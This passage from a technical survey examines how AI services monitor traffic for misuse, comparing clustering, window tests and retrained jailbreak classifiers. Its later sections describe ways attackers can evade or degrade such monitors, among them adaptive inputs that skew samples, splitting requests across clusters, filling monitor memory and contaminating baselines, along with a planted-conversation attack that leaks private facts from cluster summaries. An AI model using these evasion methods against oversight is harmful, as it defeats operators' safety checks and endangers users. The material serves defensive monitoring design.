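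When the researchers filled a user's history with copies of one session, Magnet's recall stayed at 62% or higher, while the buffer's fell from 59% to 43% with 25 copies. The copies had pushed other evidence out of the buffer's 20 places, which is a good reason to remove duplicates, as Brown and colleagues do. But Magnet can't recognise a new kind of attack, because experts have to write its checklists in advance. It also links sessions only through a single user identifier, and Isak and Dressman leave attacks spread over several accounts to future work.

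### Monitoring across accounts in commercial services

AI companies have since begun to offer this kind of monitoring to business customers, but they haven't published enough to show whether they use clustering. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that analyse a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and stolen credentials. Anthropic gives the same reason as Brown and colleagues, which is that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. Kovacs's *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026) reports that the product entered public beta in November 2026.

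In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions, including people coordinating across accounts or repeatedly probing the safeguards. OpenAI was testing it with early customers at the time. Neither announcement gives detection or false positive rates, so these products are evidence that companies take the problem seriously, but not that a particular method solves it.

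Some evidence from live traffic suggests that looking across requests catches things that single checks miss. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) relays Anthropic's account of attacks that used a stolen account or key against the customer who owned it. Anthropic caught several of these only by looking across many requests over time. An Anthropic support page gives repeated jailbreak attempts as another example of an attack visible only across requests, which matches the red-team exercise's findings.

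These services keep more of their traffic than Brown and colleagues' monitor would. When Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with its Claude Fable 5 model, many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to accept. Both companies responded with designs that let the customer hold the stored data. A monitor with 50,000 clusters and ten saved texts in each would keep only 0.17% of the example service's traffic over 30 days. Keeping so little text could make monitoring easier for customers to accept, although the saved texts would include the most sensitive ones.

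## Alternatives: periodic clustering, window tests and retrained classifiers

A company that stores its traffic for 30 days has three alternatives to clustering each output as it arrives. It can cluster a stored batch every night, test whether recent traffic differs from earlier traffic, or keep retraining an ordinary classifier. How well these methods work depends mainly on the new pattern's share of traffic and how closely it resembles harms the company already knows about.

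### Clustering a stored batch

The best documented example of periodic clustering is Clio, which Anthropic introduced in December 2024 to find out what people use Claude for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers fixed questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Each answer is a "facet".
2. An embedding model turns one of the written facets into a point, and k-means groups the points.
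3. Another model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and a short summary.
4. The system arranges thousands of clusters under a few dozen broad headings.
5. Staff browse the clusters on a map and can colour them by size, growth or safety classifier score.

Because the whole batch is on disk, k-means can go over it repeatedly and move outputs between clusters until the clusters stop changing. If the result is poor, the operator can run it again with a different question or more clusters. An online monitor can't do this once it has merged two groups and discarded their members.

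Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented transcripts with known subjects, in several languages. Clio put 94% in the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that summarising and clustering preserve a conversation's main subject. The test is little help with the medication example, because harmful and ordinary advice about tablets belong to the same broad category, so Clio could put both in one cluster and still get a perfect score.

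On live traffic, Clio revealed misuse that was not visible in any single conversation. One large cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was acceptable on its own, but the accounts were automated and coordinated. In another cluster, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to obtain sexually explicit role-play. Staff also used Clio to find accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Anthropic removed the accounts in all these cases after staff investigated them. Some of the prompts varied enough to evade simple text matching, so grouping by meaning helped find them.

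Clio can also reveal what existing filters miss. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed (correlation 0.71). Where they disagreed, the researchers found that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged advice on job applications. A cluster of harmful medication advice might also stand out by having a high concern score and hardly any flags. But the researchers treated the model's score as correct, so this comparison can't reveal harms that the model also misses.

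A clustering run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, clustering all 10 million outputs of the example service would cost about $4,900 a day. Filtering the outputs by subject first is much cheaper. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Claude to select conversations about American politics and clustered only those. If 2% of the example service's outputs concern medicine, clustering them would cost about $98 a day, plus the cost of the filter. The harmful advice would then make up one in 1,000 of the clustered outputs, instead of one in 50,000. However, the operator has to guess which subject the next harm will concern.

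Delay is the main disadvantage. If the operator clusters once a night and needs 20 similar outputs to notice a group, the medication advice goes unnoticed for between 2.4 and 26.4 hours, depending on when it starts. The average delay is about 14 hours, by which time 120 people have received the advice.

New clusters are also hard to identify. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters. A cluster that appears tonight but not last night may therefore be the same traffic divided differently. The operator can avoid this mistake by assigning last week's outputs to tonight's clusters. If a cluster receives 200 of today's outputs and none of last week's, it is probably new. This requires storing a week of embeddings, about 287 GB.

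### Minimum cluster sizes

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, each cluster must contain a minimum number of conversations and accounts, so that no summary describes one person or a small group. The models also leave private details out of the facets and summaries, then remove any cluster that still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues checked the results for 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final clusters.

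A minimum size also removes small clusters of harmful outputs. Anthropic (2026) reports that its teams use the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, to study millions of conversations. It also reports that groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, which evaluates AI models, each used it on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. A kind of output that occurs once in 50,000 conversations would appear only about five times in a sample of that size, too few to form a cluster if the minimum is 50. Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small, so the five might survive inside a larger cluster, but its description would probably not mention them. Anthropic plans to raise the minimums substantially in future studies, which is sensible for data it intends to publish but will hide more small clusters.

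Anthropic uses a different version of Clio for safety work. Tamkin and colleagues explain that this version has no minimum cluster sizes or final privacy check, and that a few authorised staff can trace its results to individual accounts. Anthropic's help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, also distinguishes the two versions. If the research version reveals violations, Anthropic passes them to its Safeguards team as aggregated data. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a companion system that summarises individual users' interactions in depth and flags possible harms. That system may find a harm that affects too few people to form a cluster.

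Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, even without a minimum cluster size. It also leaves out some customers, including trusted organisations whose contracts prevent Anthropic from keeping their data.

Reviewers should read the outputs in a cluster before they trust its title. Anthropic tells the model that writes the descriptions to prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which helps reveal harms but also exaggerates them. For example, the model may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". The facet question should also allow "nothing" as a reply, because if an operator asks what was wrong with each answer, the model will find a fault in every one.

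### Privacy leaks in cluster summaries

Cluster summaries can reveal private facts despite these protections. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran their own copy of Clio on public conversations mixed with invented medical chats. Acting as an attacker who knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, they planted conversations designed to make the summaries reveal the illness in the target's chat.

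When Qwen models ran the system, the attack identified an illness for 65% of the targets and was almost always right. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts, it identified an illness for 17% and was right every time. Larger batches gave more protection. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the attack succeeded for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations and 2% among 100,000. The auditing model in Clio's final privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries from which the attack had extracted an illness, and gave more than half of them its best privacy rating.

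Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because it publishes a study's sampling period only afterwards and the planted conversations would have to be randomly sampled and pass human review. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London also spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published clusters and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not cover attackers who plant conversations.

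Random sampling is probably the strongest of these protections. If a study draws 250,000 conversations from 30 days of the example service's traffic, each conversation has a 1 in 1,200 chance of being in the sample. A nightly safety run lacks this protection because it covers all the traffic. An operator should therefore restrict access to the run's summaries as tightly as access to the conversations themselves.

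Differential privacy instead adds random noise, which formally guarantees that no single conversation can change the result by more than a set amount. Annamalai and colleagues attacked one such system, URANIA, at a privacy setting much weaker than deployments normally use. The attack's accuracy fell to between 15% and 51%, depending on the model. Noise that hides one conversation does not necessarily hide a group of 200, so this approach could in principle suit a safety monitor. In practice, URANIA covers fewer topics and loses much of its usefulness even at weak privacy settings.

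### Testing whether traffic has changed

A window test doesn't form clusters. It compares a batch of recent texts, the window, with reference batches of earlier ordinary ones, and measures whether they seem to come from the same distribution. One common measure is maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It uses a kernel, a similarity score that is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

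MMD² = (average similarity within the window) + (average similarity within the reference) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

MMD² is the average similarity within the window plus the average within the reference batch, minus twice the average between the two. If both batches come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. Suppose the reference contains only ordinary queries, and the average similarity is 0.5 between two ordinary queries, 0.5 between two attack queries, and 0.3 between an ordinary query and an attack query. A window of only attack queries then gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4. If only 10% of the window is attack queries, the average similarity is 0.464 within the window and 0.48 between it and the reference, so the result is 0.464 + 0.5 − 0.96 = 0.004. This is a hundred times smaller because MMD² is proportional to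 the square of the attack's share of the window.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, used MMD to look for model extraction. They paired attack queries with normal ones in fourteen ways, drawing on four published extraction methods. Each window held 1,500 queries. They set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the results from comparing 1,000 pairs of normal batches, so they needed no examples of attacks to set it.

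The test raised false alarms on 0.3% of normal windows. It detected 59.0% of windows in which 5% of the queries came from an attack, 93.7% at 10%, and all of them at 25% or more. The false alarm rate was below the roughly 5% that a 95th-percentile threshold would normally give because each window's score was an average over 20 reference batches, which removes much of the random variation. With a single reference batch, the rate was 5.3%.

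The averages combine very different detection rates for different attacks. At a 5% share, the test caught every window of one attack that wrapped its questions in a fixed template, but only 4% of windows for two attacks whose queries used text from Wikipedia and looked much like normal ones. The choice of embedding model mattered less. Across five models, detection at that share ranged from 52.0% to 72.1%, and false alarms stayed at or below 1.7%.

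Window size made a much larger difference. On five of the pairs, detection at a 5% share rose from 1.2% with 100 queries per window to 74.4% with 1,500. Random variation in MMD² is roughly inversely proportional to window size, so an attack with half the share needs a window about four times as large.

This rules out the test for the medication advice, at least on the service's traffic as a whole. The advice makes up one output in 50,000, a share 2,500 times smaller than 5%, so the signal is 6.25 million times weaker. To match the 59.0% detection rate, the window would need about 9.4 billion outputs, more than two and a half years of traffic.

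The reference batches also have to be free of the harm. Liu and colleagues mixed attack queries into the reference on purpose and measured how often the test flagged each kind of window:

| Attack share in the reference | Normal windows flagged | Windows with 5% attack flagged | Windows with 10% attack flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
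| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The pattern follows from the formula for MMD², which depends on the gap between the attack's share of the window and its share of the reference. A gap of five percentage points triggers an alarm about 60% of the time, whichever side has more attack queries. If 5% of the reference is attack queries, a window with the same share therefore looks normal, while one with no attack queries looks abnormal.

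Contamination is a practical problem because ordinary traffic changes, so the operator has to update the reference. If a harm grows by one percentage point a week and the operator refreshes the reference every week, the gap never exceeds about one point. The signal is then 4% of what a five-point gap would give. Keeping an old reference avoids this, but eventually every window will look different from it. Liu and colleagues took the normal windows from the same data sets as the reference, so their false alarm rate does not account for ordinary changes such as a new phone or a new customer. Even without such changes, a rate of 0.3% would cause 20 false alarms a day in the example service, which would fill 6,667 windows a day.

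An alarm means the traffic has changed but does not identify the outputs responsible. If 5% of a flagged window is harmful, a reviewer who reads it in random order finds about one harmful text in every 20. The operator can shorten the search by scoring each text on its average similarity to the window minus its average similarity to the reference, then reading the highest-scoring texts first. In the example with 10% attack queries, the score is +0.02 for an attack query and −0.02 for an ordinary one. The highest-scoring texts are of kinds that have become more common, and clustering them would show whether they form one group or several.

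Running the test inside each large cluster would probably be more useful. If 200 harmful outputs join a cluster of 5,000 ordinary medical answers, they make up 3.8% of it. A window of about 2,500 outputs would then match the 59.0% detection rate, and the cluster receives 5,200 that day. Storing 2,500 reference embeddings for each of the 1,000 largest clusters takes about 10 GB, and a false alarm rate of 0.3% would give three false alarms a day. The calculation assumes that harmful and ordinary advice differ as much as the attack and normal queries did. They may well differ less, because their wording can be almost identical. An operator should test this with invented examples first.

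### Retraining a classifier on its own labels

A classifier gets worse as the attacks it was built to recognise change. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, using 19,650 ordinary prompts and about 3,900 jailbreaks, dated from February to December 2023. They studied universal jailbreaks, which work with almost any harmful request. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from online forums and similar sites. The researchers simulated the other 3,000 using JailbreakChat, a website where people voted for jailbreaks that worked. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks from a pool of 76, favouring those with many votes or quickly gaining them, and combined them with harmful requests.

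A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers then tried self-training. Every week, they had the detector label the new prompts and retrained it on those labels as if they were correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while the original caught 95.8%. Retraining with correct labels for every prompt did no better than self-training.

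Self-training works when attacks change slowly, because the detector still labels a new jailbreak correctly if it resembles last month's, and can then learn its new features. The simulated data probably made this easier than it would be on a real service, because each of the 76 jailbreaks appears about 40 times on average. Once the detector had recognised one a few times, it had already seen most of the text in later copies.

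Self-training also needs enough labeled data at the start. When the researchers labeled only the first week instead of the first month, self-training caught 97.3% at a false positive rate of 0.3%, while retraining with correct labels caught 99.8%. With monthly instead of weekly retraining, self-training caught 95.6%, about the same as no retraining.

The self-trained detector missed most successful attacks of new types. Piet and colleagues tested it on two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak that were not in the data, AutoDAN and GCG. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught 10% of the AutoDAN prompts and 14% of the GCG prompts.

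For such cases they built a check that needs no training and looks at what a prompt does instead of how it reads:

1. A moderation tool checks the model's answer. The check continues only if the answer is harmful.
2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request.
3. The system attaches the suspected jailbreak to ten other requests, each for a different kind of harm, which the model normally refuses.
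4. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system reports a universal jailbreak.

On the main data, the check missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, at a false positive rate of 1%, which is worse than the self-trained detector. On the new types it did much better, catching 51% of successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of successful GCG prompts. Piet and colleagues suggest using the check to flag possible new attacks for analysts, who could then add examples to the detector's training data.

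Neither method would find the medication advice. The check stops at its first step if the moderation tool doesn't flag the advice as harmful, and no jailbreak is involved anyway. Self-training could make detection worse. If the classifier scores the advice as harmless, 1,400 harmful outputs enter the training data each week with the wrong label, and the classifier becomes more likely to let such outputs through.

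The idea behind the check is still useful once clustering has found a suspicious group. An operator could take a question from the group, replace the medicine with ten others that are dangerous to stop suddenly, and count how often the model tells the user to stop taking them. If it does so for most of the ten, the fault is in the model, not just one unusual prompt.

### Which method suits which harm

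The table compares the methods on the medication example, which has 200 harmful outputs a day. The delay for online clustering assumes that the advice gets its own cluster.

| Method | Delay | Memory | Labels | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online clustering | 1 to 3 hours | about 1.2 GB, with sample texts | none | groups merged into a known cluster |
| Nightly clustering | 2 to 26 hours | 41 GB per day of embeddings, plus the texts | none | single outputs and groups below any minimum size |
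| Window test on all traffic | over two years | about 38 TB of embeddings for the window alone | none, but needs a clean reference | small groups and slow growth |
| Weekly self-training | may never detect it | all past training examples | one month | harms unlike those it knows |

Window tests are best for a fast change that affects much of the traffic, such as the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The example service produces 1,500 outputs in 13 seconds, so a test on outputs could raise an alarm within a minute if the embedding captures tone. Intended changes of style would also set off the alarm, so if it goes off just after an update, someone should read the answers before deciding whether to roll the update back. Online clustering works better for a fast harm in a small group.

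The right method for a slow harm depends on whether the harm is familiar. Self-training is cheap and works well for known attacks that change gradually, but it won't help with an unfamiliar harm that occurs four times a day. Clustering a month of stored traffic could find the 120 cases from that month. Clustering only the 2% of outputs about medicine would cost about $2,900 at Clio's 2024 price.

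Clustering can find a rare harm only if it recurs. Nightly clustering without a minimum cluster size has the best chance of finding a group that makes up one in 50,000 outputs, because it can regroup the day's traffic several times. To catch a dangerous output that occurs just once, the operator has to rely on a model that judges each output separately.

For a wholly new harm, the operator should use clustering and have a reviewer or a language model read the new groups, since a retrained classifier starts from the harms it was already trained to detect. Online and nightly clustering work well together. If the harmful advice forms its own cluster, the online monitor limits how many people receive it. If the online monitor merges the advice with ordinary answers about tablets, the nightly run gives the operator a second chance to separate them.

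## When inputs are chosen in response to the monitor

When a service refuses a request, the user can rephrase it and try again, so a monitor's decisions affect which outputs it processes next. Many proofs about streaming algorithms do not account for this feedback, so whether their guarantees hold depends on how the stream is generated.

In natural traffic, nobody is trying to defeat the monitor. The medication advice in the example comes from a fault in the model, and that fault does not react to alarms. An oblivious stream may be hostile, but its author chooses the whole stream before the monitor starts. The author may know the monitor's algorithm and choose the worst possible order, but cannot know how the algorithm's random choices will turn out. In an adaptive stream, each new item may depend on everything the monitor has reported so far.

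A stream can be adaptive even when nobody is trying to defeat the monitor. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, point out that when people choose from a list of recommended films, their choices become data for the next list. A chatbot's operator can create similar feedback if an alarm leads developers to retrain the model, because every later output then depends on that alarm. Woodruff and Zhou warn that even harmless feedback can invalidate the usual proofs. An algorithm may still work well without its proof, but someone who deliberately searches for inputs that defeat it is more likely to find them than an ordinary user is.

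### What refusals and bans reveal

In Woodruff and Zhou's opening example, an internet provider's monitor flags suspicious traffic and limits the senders' rates, and the senders then spread out their traffic to avoid detection. Refusals and account bans give a chatbot's users similar information. A user can infer from a refusal that one text crossed a threshold, and from a ban that a group of requests probably did. A delay is also informative, because in Brown and colleagues' monitor only about 1% of requests wait for a language model's review. These reactions all depend on the summary, though they don't show it directly.

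Inputs chosen in response to the monitor are a particular problem for methods that make random choices. Suppose the items in a stream are numbers between 0 and 1, the monitor keeps each one with a fixed probability, and the sender can find out which ones it keeps. The sender always submits the midpoint of a range, starting with the whole range from 0 to 1, then moves to the upper half of the range if the monitor keeps the item and to the lower half if it doesn't. The first five items might be 0.5 (dropped), 0.25 (kept), 0.375 (dropped), 0.3125 (kept) and 0.34375 (dropped). The sample then contains the two smallest of the five numbers. However long the sender continues, every kept item is smaller than every dropped one, so the sample represents only one end of the data.

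The trick needs ever finer numbers, because each step halves the range. A 4-byte number typically runs out of digits after about two dozen steps. Sampling is therefore fairly easy to repair. Woodruff and Zhou present a proof that a sample measures the share of traffic in any one chosen group to within ε, except with probability δ, if its expected size is at least

10 · ln(4/δ) / ε².

This holds even if the sender sees the whole sample at every step, because the monitor decides independently at random whether to sample each item after the sender has submitted it. To cover many groups at once, the operator divides δ by the number of groups, so the required sample size grows only logarithmically with that number.

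With ε and δ both at 1%, the formula gives a sample of about 600,000 outputs, which is feasible. But the medication advice makes up only 0.002% of traffic, so ε would have to be below 0.002%. The required sample would then be about 150 billion outputs, and a day has only 10 million. A robust sample can therefore give accurate estimates for the large topics and still contain nothing from a rare cluster.

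An algorithm is more vulnerable if it makes its random choices once and uses them for the whole stream. For example, the AMS sketch (Alon, Matias and Szegedy) estimates the sum of the squared counts of each kind of item. It gives each kind a random sign and keeps a running total, adding 1 for each item with a plus sign and subtracting 1 for each item with a minus sign. On average, the square of the total equals the correct sum. But someone who knows 100 kinds with a plus sign can send one item of each, which makes the total 100 and the estimate 10,000, when the correct sum is 100.

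Practical versions average many such totals, but this doesn't solve the problem. *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) proves that an adversary who sees only the estimates can push them more than 50% away from the truth with 99% probability. The number of updates needed grows only in proportion to the number of totals.

Locality-sensitive hashing, which some first-story detectors use to find similar texts quickly, also relies on random projections that stay the same for a long time. An operator could draw new projections every day. This would require reassigning 50,000 stored centres to buckets, which is little work compared with processing 10 million outputs.

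### Deterministic methods

A deterministic algorithm makes no random choices that a sender could learn and exploit. As Ben-Eliezer and colleagues note, such algorithms are automatically robust because their guarantees hold for every possible input. The proof for the doubling algorithm uses only the triangle inequality and the points that have arrived, so the algorithm covers any stream a sender produces within 8 times the best possible radius, even if the monitor's entire memory is public. The sliding-window algorithm of Cohen-Addad and colleagues is also deterministic, so the same reasoning applies to traffic that expires.

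However, the guarantee still applies only to coverage. In the earlier example on a line, a stray output at 400 made the harmful cluster at 46 lose its centre, yet the algorithm still met its guarantee. An adaptive sender could cause such a merger on purpose, and the guarantee would still hold. It may not even limit coverage for embeddings that are unit vectors, which are never more than 2 apart. If the best possible radius is 0.25 or more, a factor of 8 allows any output to share a centre with any other.

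The online k-means method of Bhattacharjee and colleagues is partly deterministic. Its background doubling algorithm keeps its guarantee under adaptive input, but the proof of the bound on total loss covers only streams fixed in advance. That bound may well hold for adaptive streams too, because the method makes a new random choice for each point.

### Making a randomised algorithm robust

Many streaming problems have no deterministic solution that uses little memory. For these, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues defined robustness as a game in which the algorithm must keep estimating one quantity, such as the number of different items so far. In each round, the adversary chooses an update, the algorithm processes it and outputs an estimate, and the adversary records the estimate. The adversary has unlimited computing power and wins if any estimate is off by more than a fraction ε of the true value.

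The paper's solution relies on answers that rarely need to change. For example, if nobody can remove items, the number of different items can only rise, and it can rise by 10% only about 170 times between 1 and 10 million. The paper calls the largest possible number of such changes the flip number. An algorithm that publishes a new answer only when the old one has become too inaccurate gives an adversary few chances to learn anything.

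The first technique, sketch switching, runs many independent copies of an ordinary randomised algorithm on the same stream:

1. Make one copy active, and keep publishing the old answer while it is within ε/2 of the active copy's answer.
2. When the difference becomes too large, publish the active copy's answer.
3. Retire that copy and activate the next.

Until a copy's answer appears, the adversary sees the same published number every time. The adversary could therefore have written the stream up to that moment in advance, so the ordinary guarantee applies. The algorithm never uses that copy again afterwards. The number of copies is the flip number for changes of ε/8. This is about 1,300 in the example with ε = 10%, so the simplest version uses about 1,300 times the memory. Later methods reduced this greatly. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues describe one by Hassidim and others that uses differential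 privacy to hide each copy's random choices. The number of copies it needs grows with the square root of the flip number. Woodruff and Zhou describe algorithms for several problems with additions only that use hardly more memory than ordinary ones.

The second technique, computation paths, uses a single copy of the algorithm with a much smaller probability of failure. An adversary with a fixed strategy sends one stream for each possible history of published answers. If the number of histories is limited, the algorithm can be reliable enough to succeed on all the corresponding streams.

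The same counting argument shows why an operator might limit visible reactions. Suppose a monitor bans at most ten accounts a day, and each ban reveals only which of the 10 million outputs triggered it. This gives about e^146 possible histories. To keep the overall risk of failure at 1%, the risk for any one fixed stream has to be 1% divided by e^146. Many randomised algorithms need memory proportional to the logarithm of 1 divided by that risk. The logarithm rises from 4.6 to 151, or about 33-fold. If the monitor instead visibly refuses 1% of all outputs, the logarithm rises about 120,000-fold.

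A simpler approach is to make new random choices each day and reveal nothing that depends on them until the day is over. That day's outputs then can't depend on those choices. This suits nightly clustering, but bans and refusals based on the summary would be delayed by up to a day. In the medication example, up to 200 people would receive the advice during that delay.

The framework protects estimates of a single number, such as the smallest possible total distance from the points to their nearest of k centres, which only rises as points arrive. A clustering also includes the positions of the centres, which can change a lot while the total barely changes. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues leave open how to extend the flip number to answers with many dimensions.

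### Coresets when points are only added

Clustering has a more direct solution if points are only added. Braverman, Hassidim and colleagues (2021) proved in *Adversarial Robustness of Streaming Algorithms through Importance Sampling* that merge and reduce, a standard way of building coresets, is already robust. The algorithm cuts the stream into blocks and replaces each block with a coreset. Whenever it has two coresets at the same level, it combines them and reduces them to a new coreset, so it keeps only a few in memory.

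The method is robust because the algorithm makes its random choices for a block after the block is complete. A sender may learn which points the algorithm selected, but can no longer change the block. The coreset also approximates the clustering objective for every choice of centres, so later points cannot make it inaccurate for the block it summarises. The result covers k-means, k-median (which minimises total distance instead of total squared distance) and k-center, and requires no change to existing programs.

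The stated memory bound is far too large for the example service. For k-means with 50,000 centres and ε = 0.5, it exceeds 50 trillion points for a single day, even without its constants and some logarithmic factors. An operator could still use merge and reduce with a coreset of practical size, since the argument about new random choices doesn't depend on the size. The operator would then need to test the coreset's accuracy, and even an accurate coreset can omit the medication advice.

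### When senders can also remove points

The problem is harder when senders can also remove points. Chatbot users can often delete their conversations, and an operator may have to remove these from the monitor's summary too. An adaptive user can then choose what leaves the data as well as what enters it.

In this setting, no small coreset can be robust. Suppose an algorithm publishes a coreset of 100,000 of the day's 10 million outputs, and the adversary deletes those outputs. The algorithm has to publish a new coreset from the remaining outputs, and the adversary deletes that one too. After 100 rounds, the algorithm has published every output. The deletions gave it no information about the outputs that remained, so it must have stored all of them from the start.

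*Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms for (k, z)-Clustering* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) avoids this problem by maintaining a cost oracle instead of returning data points. Given any set C of at most k centres, the oracle estimates the clustering cost to within a factor of 1 ± ε. The cost is the sum of distances for k-median and of squared distances for k-means. With constant probability, this accuracy holds for every set C after every update. A coreset can provide the same estimates, but an oracle can also be a set of statistics from which nobody can read off individual points.

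The memory needed is proportional to kd, where d is the number of dimensions, times logarithmic factors and a power of 1/ε. With 50,000 centres and 1,024 dimensions, kd is about 51 million numbers, or 205 MB before those factors. The centres themselves take up that much, and Guo and colleagues cite a proof that no oracle can use much less. The only earlier robust algorithm for this setting handled k-median but not k-means, and its error factor grew with d. Even for oblivious streams, the best earlier method for k-median needed memory proportional to d⁴.

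The algorithm stays robust by dividing time into blocks. After 15 updates, for example, it uses blocks of 8, 4, 2 and 1 updates. Each block has an ordinary randomised summary, which the algorithm uses in its answers only once the block is complete. The adversary can react to these answers but cannot change past updates. An answer after 10 million updates combines at most 24 blocks. The full version also groups updates by the scale of the data, so that errors from a time with many points do not spoil the estimate after most of those points are gone.

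Another step reduces the number of dimensions with random projections. A single projection would be vulnerable in the same way as the AMS sketch, because an adversary could look for points whose distances it distorts. Guo and colleagues average the results of many projections and prove that the average is accurate for all possible points and sets of centres at once, so the adversary can't find an input that makes it inaccurate. The internal state of the other summaries still has to stay secret, so the theorem doesn't apply if someone steals the monitor's memory.

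The main obstacle to using this algorithm is its running time. It finds nearly optimal centres by trying every possible set and using the oracle to evaluate each one. Even if each coordinate could take only ten values, the number of possible sets would have about 51 million digits. Maintaining the oracle involves a similar search for reference points. Guo and colleagues also give a faster algorithm for k-median, which finds centres within a constant factor of the optimum in time polynomial in kd per update. That may still be too slow, because the theorem leaves the power of kd unspecified. If the power were two, each update would take over two quadrillion operations.

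Most monitors don't need the full result. If data leaves a monitor only by expiring, senders can choose when an output arrives, but it leaves with everything else of the same age. The attack on coresets fails because nobody can remove only the points in the coreset. Guo and colleagues' algorithm could treat expiry as a series of deletions, but each deletion has to specify the point it removes, so the operator would have to store the embeddings for the whole window, which takes 1.2 TB for 30 days. For this kind of monitor, the more useful part of the result is the principle of using a random summary only once its block is complete.

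### Accurate costs and missed clusters

An estimate of clustering cost can be robust and still too coarse to detect a small new cluster. Suppose the average squared distance in a day's traffic is 0.16, so the total k-means cost is 1.6 million. The 200 harmful outputs share a centre with ordinary medical answers and lie about 0.45 from it. Giving them their own centre would reduce the cost by at most 200 × 0.45², or about 40. An oracle with ε = 10% can be wrong by 160,000, so its estimates cannot show whether the extra centre helps. To detect the difference, ε would have to be below 0.0025%. Even if memory grew only with 1/ε², reducing ε that far would require 16 million times as much memory.

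The oracle also supplies no sample texts, so reviewers would learn that some set of centres fits the traffic well but would have no examples to read.

The simple distance-threshold rule, which opens a new centre for any output more than r from every stored one, gives a limited guarantee about detection. Suppose all members of a new group are within r/2 of each other, and the first to arrive is more than r from every stored centre. That first member opens a new centre. Every other centre is more than r from it, because the rule never opens a centre within r of another. By the triangle inequality, the other centres are more than r/2 from every member of the group, while the new centre is at most r/2 away. Each later member therefore joins the new centre, and its count includes the whole group, regardless of what the senders know or send in between.

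The conditions are strict. With r = 0.63, the members need a similarity of at least 0.95 to each other, and perhaps only close paraphrases are that similar. The medication advice is 0.45 from an existing centre, so it would not get its own centre. The centres also have to stay in place, so the monitor cannot use running averages or merge or delete centres, and it needs unlimited memory for new ones. A theorem that covered groups close to existing clusters and required only fixed memory would be much more useful, but none of the results on robust clustering provides one.

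All these theorems also take the points as given. They hold for any points an adversary chooses, so they cover every embedding a text could have, but they do not guarantee that texts with the same purpose get nearby embeddings. Someone who controls a text's wording can influence its embedding, and Brown and colleagues' red-teamers spread related requests over neighbouring clusters this way. When a monitor embeds outputs, users probably have less control because they affect the wording only through prompts. An operator could compare results from two unrelated embedding models, since wording that separates texts under one may not do so under the other. This doubles the computation needed for embedding and the storage needed for the points.

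### Known defences and their costs

Even if attackers never learn a monitor's random choices, they can degrade it, for example by filling its memory. The memory used by Mo and colleagues' streaming DBSCAN grows with the number of outliers, and they note that an attacker may have placed these outliers. The usual defence is to delete unconfirmed centres quickly, as DenStream does, but the monitor then misses harms that build up slowly. An operator can also limit how many new centres each account may open. These limits most affect large customers with varied traffic, and are less effective against someone with many accounts.

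An attacker can also blur the boundary between clusters, for example by producing outputs that link two groups into one chain. A smaller radius and fixed centres make this harder, as does sending small clusters to reviewers before linking them. These measures require more memory for centres and leave reviewers with many more small clusters to read. If the attacker instead splits one group between several clusters, the monitor can pool evidence from neighbouring clusters, as Brown and colleagues' monitor does, but the operator must then accept more false alarms or set a higher threshold.

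Finally, hostile traffic can contaminate the baseline, the record of normal traffic that the monitor uses for comparison. Liu and colleagues showed this by mixing attack queries into the baseline of their window test. An older baseline avoids this problem but causes more and more false alarms as ordinary traffic changes. An operator can also use a baseline that reviewers have checked, but at 1,000 outputs a day, reading 10,000 occupies the whole team for ten days, and even that sample would probably contain none of the medication advice.
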